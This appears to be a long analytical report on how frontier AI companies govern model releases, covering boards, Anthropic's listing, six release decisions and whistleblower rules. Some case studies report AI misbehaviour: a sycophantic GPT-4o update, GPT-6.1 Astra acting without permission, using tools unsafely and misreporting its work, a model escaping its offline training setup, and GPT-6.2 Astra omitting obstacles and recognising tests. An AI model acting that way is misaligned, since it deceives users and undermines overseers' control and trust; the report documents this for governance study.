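Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published much less about who decides. Their entries in the table come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, which date from 2025 or earlier.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto or reverse | Who is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Staff, who can request a summary |
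| Anthropic, usual route | Internal specialists, other staff, some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody within the procedure; the board keeps its general power over executives | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic, when a marginal argument plays a major role | The same | The two executives, with the board and the trust | Board or trust, by withholding approval | Other staff |
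| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named | Government authorities, in some cases |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines; outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Not named | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Designated senior executives | Not named; internal audit checks the process | The public, through published results |
| xAI | Not specified | Not clearly specified | Not named | Not specified |

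Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that had a role in governance, but version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase in the table. The councils may well still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell whether they do.

Shareholders' votes also limit what some boards can do. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Google's parent, Alphabet. These founders could vote out directors who overruled them on an important release.

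In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how well companies document such arrangements. Two researchers gave initial scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers read only the published frameworks, and gave a firm commitment more credit than a statement that the company "may" do something.

Companies scored fairly well on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and six, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, scored 75%. The other two, xAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, scored 10% each. Scores were low for independent checks on whoever decides. The median was zero for having a management risk committee and for having an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median for risk governance as a whole was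 20%. Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15%, xAI 16%, OpenAI 35% and Anthropic 49%.

A company can score well on its go/no-go procedure while giving one executive almost complete control, because the criterion assesses how clearly the company states who decides and on what basis. The scores also measure documents rather than conduct, and a company may have stronger checks than it publishes or may ignore the ones it does publish. In the study's example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. The scores for Anthropic are out of date, since they cover version 2.2 of its policy.

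### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have, because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and investors had no seats on it. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

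Pressure from employees and Microsoft reversed the dismissal, without a court ruling or shareholder vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied most of its computing power. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. If most of them had left, the board would have had few people to run the company.

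Later testimony showed how poorly the directors had prepared. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and much of its evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

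According to other accounts, the board struggled to get information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. For example, the journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that he told the board an internal safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, but that the documents Toner requested showed approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director heard about it from an employee.

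The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board blocked a single dangerous release. Employees who would leave over the loss of their chief executive might accept a three-month delay, especially if the directors could explain it. The episode is stronger evidence about dismissal as a safeguard. The chief executive knows that directors will hesitate to use dismissal over one model, because it puts the whole company at risk.

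It also shows how much a board depends on the people it oversees for information. If Hagey's account is right, the directors had the legal power to require safety approval for GPT-4's features, but could use it only because one of them asked for the paperwork. A month after the crisis, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the board an explicit right to reverse decisions. The safety committee created later helps more, because its members have a reason to ask for such paperwork routinely.

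### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's main structural safeguard resembles the one that OpenAI's board used in 2023. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trust cannot block a model outside the marginal-risk route, and influencing who runs the company is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

The stock-market listing in November 2026 makes that influence harder to use. Suppose a listed AI company is worth $1 trillion and its shares fall 5% when directors delay a model. Investors lose $50 billion on paper in a day, and an employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000, but nobody ever sees the harm that the delay prevented. An unlisted company may lose just as much value, but it has no share price that updates every few seconds to show the loss.

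Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The law broadly protects its directors if shareholders sue them for accepting financial losses to put safety first, provided the decision was informed and disinterested.

The same protection covers directors who balance the other way. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone injured in an attack carried out with a model's help cannot sue the company for breaching it. The duty is valuable because it allows directors to be cautious, but it hardly forces them to be.

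US securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose the main risks to investors in its prospectus, including that its board may sacrifice profit for safety. Investors who have had that warning will find it harder to claim that the company deceived them if a delay proves costly. They can still sell their shares or press for different directors.

Founders' votes could shield the company from that pressure. They count in elections for the seats that the trust does not fill, and in any shareholder vote on the trust itself. Anthropic disclosed in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Founders with a large block of votes could defeat such an attempt by outside investors, but they could also help weaken the trust if they fell out with the trustees.

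The founders' incentives are mixed. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they gain personally from a higher share price, but a founder who plans to fund good causes with the money still has a reason to want more of it. Much therefore depends on their judgement, which the trust was supposed to check.

### Leaving it to executives, or giving someone else a veto

Executives usually know the most about a model and can act quickly. OpenAI imposed stricter controls on Astra after only a few days of tests. Waiting for a part-time committee to understand the evidence could have been dangerous. Executives also control the staff and computing power that safeguards need. And if one named person accepts the risk, everyone knows whom to blame. Requiring a second approval can blur that responsibility, because the chief executive and the committee may each rely on the other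 to catch mistakes.

An independent body can also be too cautious. Its members will face criticism if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but probably none if they block one that would have sped up medical research.

Executives have an interest in going ahead, so there is a case for giving someone else a veto. Suppose a chief executive wrongly approves 10% of harmful models, and a second reviewer would do the same. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful models get past both. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of good models, adding the reviewer raises the share of good models held back from 10% to 19%. That increase is worth accepting when a single mistake could kill thousands of people, but not for an ordinary product.

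A veto helps less if the reviewer relies on the chief executive's information. If the reviewer repeats half of the chief executive's wrong approvals because both read the same misleading report, 5% of harmful models get through instead of 1%. The veto may still delay models almost as much as before. It is much more useful if the reviewer can question staff directly and commission tests.

On balance, the case for a veto over the most dangerous decisions is stronger than the case against it. Executives can keep control of routine releases and emergency pauses, where speed matters most. For a model that crosses one of the highest capability thresholds, a company can require approval from people whom the chief executive neither appoints nor pays and who see the evidence before the launch date is set. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published procedure requires this for every such model.

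## What companies did in six release decisions

A company's procedure matters most when a launch date is close and the evidence is mixed. Enough is public to compare six such decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between May 2024 and September 2026. Two launches went ahead despite staff misgivings. Anthropic released one model slightly late and another with stronger safeguards, and gave a third only to selected organisations. OpenAI shelved the last of the six and later released a successor. To compare the decisions, a reader needs to know what the company knew, what pushed it to hurry, who had doubts, what it decided and what followed.

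### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which later powered ChatGPT, five months after introducing its first Preparedness Framework. The framework allowed a release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, so staff had to test the model before the launch.

Most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from anonymous employees who spoke to *The Washington Post* that July. According to Futurism's summary of the newspaper's report, OpenAI squeezed the tests into one week to meet its launch date. One source complained that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which may be why the date was hard to move.

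Employees objected that a week was too short. A member of the preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, disagreed and told the newspaper that rehearsals had left enough time, but admitted that the testing had been squeezed and recalled the team saying "Let's not do it again". Rav Ayag of the news site Rappler writes that OpenAI had also lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but conceded that employees had found the launch stressful.

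Both accounts could be true. Rehearsals let staff run the tests quickly on the final model, but don't give them time to investigate a surprising result. Planning a party early suggests that the people in charge did not expect the tests to change the release date, but it doesn't prove that anyone ignored a warning.

OpenAI launched on schedule. In August it published the model's system card, which rated the overall risk as "medium", the highest rating the framework allowed for a release. No known catastrophe followed, but that is little evidence of the tests' quality, because a safe model would cause no catastrophe whether its tests were hurried or thorough.

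### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Shortly before Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Infobae, an Argentine news site retelling a Bloomberg article, describes strong pressure to go ahead. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

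Anthropic's policy at the time set specific criteria for the risk that worried the staff. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model at ASL-2 might give instructions for a weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would provide. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet belonged at ASL-3, Anthropic would have to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so immediately, it would have to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the launch.

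Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to wait "painful". When Bloomberg reported on it a few months later, no serious harm had come to light.

The direct cost of the delay was probably small. In April Anthropic projected revenue of $2 billion a year, or a little under $40 million a week, and it kept selling its existing models during the delay. The test results were also what the company wanted. The case is good evidence that safety staff could hold up a launch for a few days, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly and the safeguards had needed another six months.

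### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two months later, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' misgivings. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

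The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and trains the model to produce answers that score well. For this update, it added a measure based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main measure that had been limiting sycophancy.

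OpenAI's results before the launch were mostly favourable. The update did well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. There had also been an earlier sign of trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

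Days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee boasted publicly that the company had never released a GPT-4o update so fast, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The favourable numbers also had commercial appeal. Employees called the winning version HH, and users who tried it were more likely to come back every day, according to a passage of the *Times* investigation quoted by the blogger varunprajan in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*.

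The doubts came from testers who talked to the model and judged its behavior, which OpenAI called "vibe checks". Some of them thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

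The A/B test could not have caught the problem, because users rate a model highly when it flatters them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on how pleased users were.

OpenAI had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the rollout, but the framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons, not flattery. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user numbers looked good.

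### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Three months after the scare over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found in tests that Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID. Staff had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections, but they could not rule it out.

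No particular deadline is publicly known, though competitors were clearly in a hurry. According to Obsolete, Google DeepMind had gone weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk from months to days.

Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22 with ASL-3 protections, a step it called "precautionary and provisional". It could remove the protections if further study showed that the model did not need them. The protections included classifiers, better detection of attempts to get around them, rewards for outsiders who found weaknesses, and stronger security against theft. Anthropic had expected to need these measures and began work on them months earlier, which is probably why it could release the model without a visible delay.

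The recorded doubts came from outside the company. Anthropic had promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had since released a model under ASL-3 protections, but Obsolete found no definition of ASL-4 in the current policy. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date because an October 2024 revision had turned the levels into sets of safeguards, and that the policy did describe the abilities that would call for ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4, and that these were missing.

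Anthropic seems to have followed the policy in force in May 2025, so the charge is really that it had dropped the promise earlier without drawing much attention to the change. The change appeared in a marked-up document linked from the company's website, but not in the main list of revisions. The promise was worth keeping because a company that defines its next threshold early does so before it has a valuable model close to that threshold. Also in May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic decided to leave sophisticated insiders out of a security standard that Opus 4 was the first model to need.

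Anthropic made a sound decision to add safeguards but did not fully carry it out for almost a year, because the biological classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic went much further with Claude Mythos Preview by keeping it off general sale. The model broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

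Such a model can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. A general release would have given both groups access on the same day. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could scan their own software first.

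Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The prediction was a reason to get the model to defenders quickly, but it also meant that Anthropic could keep it from everyone else for a while.

There is no public record of a dispute inside the company. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the large number of vulnerabilities to come might justify a huge investment of time and money, but called the restriction bad news for people who were not trusted partners. A programme for 50 large organisations leaves out most maintainers of small projects, who also have vulnerable software.

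Anthropic gave up ordinary sales of its best model. It also committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The credits probably cost it less than $100 million, since they pay for use of its own product. In return, the company gained publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest technology firms.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 each. Anthropic found that checking, disclosing and repairing them was now the bottleneck. This matters for judging the delay, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not repaired. On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems.

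In the same announcement, Anthropic said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos that same June. This was Claude Fable 5, the first of a series that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as a way to offer Mythos-level ability more broadly by blocking or limiting its use in risky areas. Models of this class therefore reached the general public two to three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although a US government order then temporarily suspended access.

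Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in less than four weeks, but it seems more likely that it settled for less precise ones than it had wanted. Blocking a whole area of work is easier than stopping attackers while letting defenders continue, and vetted security teams still have to apply for access to the fuller abilities.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because of what it could do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). It also tended to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. In some tests it did not accurately disclose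 what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and customers would have noticed the improvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. The two are closely related, since a more persistent model is more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

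OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and its annual developer conference was a day away. Anthropic was winning customers with Opus 5.5. But recent events made a release awkward. On September 20 a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline had found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. Altman had also joined calls that month for the industry to slow down, and would have had trouble explaining why OpenAI was releasing a model that ignored limits.

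On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, after the *Journal* broke the story, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain is the only person whose doubts are public, and nobody is on record as having argued for release. On September 29 OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to GPT-6 Astra on many tests at a fifth of the cost, according to Schenck (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*.

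OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was then seeking funding at a $1.25 trillion valuation and that Anthropic was days from its stock-market listing. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

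OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported poorly to users, so the company cannot have required GPT-6.2 Astra to match GPT-6 Astra on every measure. That may be reasonable, since the new model's omissions could be much less serious than the old one's deception. An outsider would need both models' scores and OpenAI's required level to check this. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its good scores less reassuring.

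### Evidence, delays and rules

| Decision | Evidence that carried most weight | Delay before general release | Was the formal framework decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A week of tests that gave OpenAI no reason to stop | None known | It required the tests, but the launch date limited them |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A staff warning, then almost a week of tests on biological weapons | A few days | Yes |
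| GPT-4o update | Users' approval, over testers' misgivings | None; OpenAI began withdrawing it after four days | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Tests that could not rule out a threshold | None known | Yes, by requiring stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Two to three months, until a version with more safeguards | Apparently not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor on alignment tests | Never released; its successor took nearly two months | Apparently not |

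Staff doubts had more influence when the company already had a rule for handling them. At Anthropic in February 2025, the warning about biological weapons led to a specific question, a set of tests and a known consequence if the model failed. At OpenAI two months later, testers could say only that the model felt off. There was no rule for what to do next, so the company had to weigh their impressions against favourable numbers. The two companies' cultures may also explain part of the difference, and two cases are too few to separate the explanations.

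The longest delays, however, seem to have come from judgements outside the published thresholds. Anthropic had not included cyberattacks among the four types of harm it rated in its February 2026 report, and its policy does not appear to have required it to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for its conduct, but it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra also met that threshold, and OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Companies can use thresholds to decide which safeguards to add, but thresholds do not help much with unlisted dangers or with models that behave badly in ordinary work.

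This is an argument for keeping some discretion, but discretion also led to the sycophantic update. After that mistake, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. Such decisions were also more formal by late 2026 than in 2025. OpenAI had stage-by-stage safety reviews and had tightened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face break-in. A decision "outside the thresholds" was therefore not necessarily made on instinct, although the public cannot see exactly what the requirements were.

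None of the delays lasted longer than about three months. That is enough time to run more tests, build a filter or retrain a model, but probably not to solve a basic problem in alignment. In every case the company had other models to sell while it waited, so none had to choose between releasing a dangerous model and having nothing competitive to offer. That choice would be a much harder test of a company's restraint.

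### How the public learns of these decisions

These six cases are not a fair sample, because companies have good reasons to publicise restraint and keep quiet about haste. Anthropic itself announced the restrictions on Mythos Preview, and the press reported Amodei's own description of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay as painful. Jain gave an interview about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the story to lower expectations before its conference. The public learned of the hurried tests of GPT-4o only because employees talked to a newspaper two months later. OpenAI was unusually frank about the sycophantic update, but users had already seen the problem by then.

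The effect on the record can be large. Suppose companies make 100 release decisions. They delay 20 for safety and rush the other 80. They publicise 15 of the delays, and leaks reveal 5 of the rushed releases. An outsider who counts the known cases will conclude that companies delayed 75% of releases for safety, when they actually delayed 20%.

The bias can also run the other way. Employees who leak are often unhappy, and those who thought the tests were adequate have less reason to call a journalist. A company may delay a model for safety and never mention it, or blame the delay on a technical problem. Some sceptics cited by Bloomberg suspect that talk of danger is advertising, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds very powerful. In the case of Mythos Preview, the thousands of flaws that partners found with it are evidence against that suspicion. The suspicion is harder to dismiss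 when a company describes a danger but publishes nothing to support the claim.

All six decisions also come from two companies that publish more than most of their competitors. A better record would cover routine releases as well as dramatic ones. For every model, a company could publish when it set the launch date, when the main safety tests began and ended, and whether any result changed the plan. Those facts would have settled much of the argument about GPT-4o without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

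## Objections from inside the company

The Anthropic staff whose warning delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the support of a company rule and a chief executive who was willing to wait. Employees without that support need other ways to object, which are often slower, more public or riskier for their careers.

### From a comment on a draft to a public warning

The quietest way to object is to comment on a document before anyone signs it. Anthropic collects staff comments on each draft Risk Report and passes them to the two executives who must approve it. It also shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can complain if the public version leaves out too much. Commenting takes little courage, but the executives can approve the report despite the comments.

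Someone who fears punishment can report anonymously, but this works poorly for technical objections. Often only a few people know enough to raise one, so colleagues can guess who did.

An employee can also bypass the chief executive and take concerns to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent directors a memo about weak security. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the memo was the real reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

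Employees can also object more publicly by talking to outside evaluators, signing a joint letter, resigning, or giving information to a regulator or a journalist. A joint letter lowers the risk to each signer, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a thousand. People who resign are free to speak, but they lose access to the company's next model.

### What the written rules protect

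| Rules | Whom they protect | What people can report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Staff | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer; a director, if the report concerns the officer |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Employees, interns and contractors | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Managers, the Compliance team, an anonymous line, any relevant public authority |
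| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage severe risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower law | Employees, former employees, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | The company and public authorities; the public in limited circumstances |

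Anthropic revised its noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. Anthropic says the revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company must investigate each report promptly, record its findings and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to stop anyone raising safety concerns by using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company.

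The policy's main weakness is its narrow scope. In its analysis of the previous version, the AI Whistleblower Initiative noted that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy and left other misconduct to rules that Anthropic had not published. This matters more since February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels. Before then, an employee who thought a release was too dangerous could have reported a possible breach of that promise. Now the same release may fully comply with the policy, leaving the employee with no breach to report.

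OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers more subjects but handles them differently. OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, aims to acknowledge them within two business days, and normally gives an update within 30 days. Safety concerns go to its Compliance team, which asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

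This makes some sense, because compliance officers cannot settle a technical dispute about a model. But if an employee believes that the right people had all the facts and still decided badly, the employee may learn only that the right people made the decision. OpenAI counts intentional violations of safety policy as misconduct but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, so an accidental breach of the framework may get no formal investigation.

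Internal policies also give employees few rights that a court would enforce, as AIWI warns, because American technology companies can usually dismiss people at will. AIWI cites research finding that more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. But most people complain inside the company first, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal complaints were no riskier than external ones.

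SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, creates enforceable rights. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Officers and directors must receive summaries at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). If a court orders a company to stop retaliating, the order stays in force during an appeal (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*, 2026).

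The law's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A researcher who trains models may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations. Employees also need "reasonable cause" to believe that a catastrophic risk exists, meaning one that could endanger 50 lives or cause $1 billion in damage. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer a "good faith" test, which is easier to meet, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. A report about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 would probably not have qualified under either test. The provisions are part of California's labour code, so they cover only people with California employment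 contracts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes.

EU law protects more kinds of people and, unlike SB 53, sometimes protects those who go to the press. They qualify only if they first reported the problem officially and didn't get proper action in time, if they reasonably believe it presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they have reason to fear that an official report would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. The concern must also involve a breach of EU law, so the law doesn't protect someone who speaks out about a lawful training run because they think it's reckless.

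All four sets of rules handle violations better than they handle disagreements about how much risk to accept. Most objections that became public between 2024 and 2026 were disagreements about risk.

### Departures and silence at OpenAI, 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI far more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added in a joint post that OpenAI was willing to delay releases for safety.

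OpenAI disbanded the team that week. The company said it had begun merging the team's work into other groups weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), so the resignation may not have caused the breakup. Leike's complaint about computing power produced no visible change.

A related dispute over exit agreements did lead to a change. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, often most of their total pay, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and described the practice to Vox. He gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's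 vested equity. Vox then found Altman's signature on company documents that contained such terms.

OpenAI released former employees from the agreements within days of the public learning about them. The company had kept the terms for years, so publicity fairly clearly caused the reversal. In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

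Between those two events, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous channels for raising concerns with boards and regulators, welcome criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

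The signatories gave few examples of dangerous conduct. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that their agreements with the company may have forbidden them to say more. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that the subject needed rigorous debate.

Several of the letter's demands later became company policy or law, but the letter may have had less influence on those changes than the sequence suggests. OpenAI says it introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the letter. Its January 2026 whistleblower policy came out the month SB 53 took effect, and Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* cites SB 53 and the EU's AI Act as laws that specifically require such protections. The letter may well have helped persuade California's legislators, but there is stronger evidence that companies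 acted because of the law.

### Early 2026: two resignations and a warning by email

Two researchers left their AI companies in the same week of February 2026, for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision he opposed, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had begun putting ads in ChatGPT, where people had confided private thoughts. OpenAI promised to label the ads and not let them influence answers, but Hitzig doubted the promise would last (Tech Brew, 2026).

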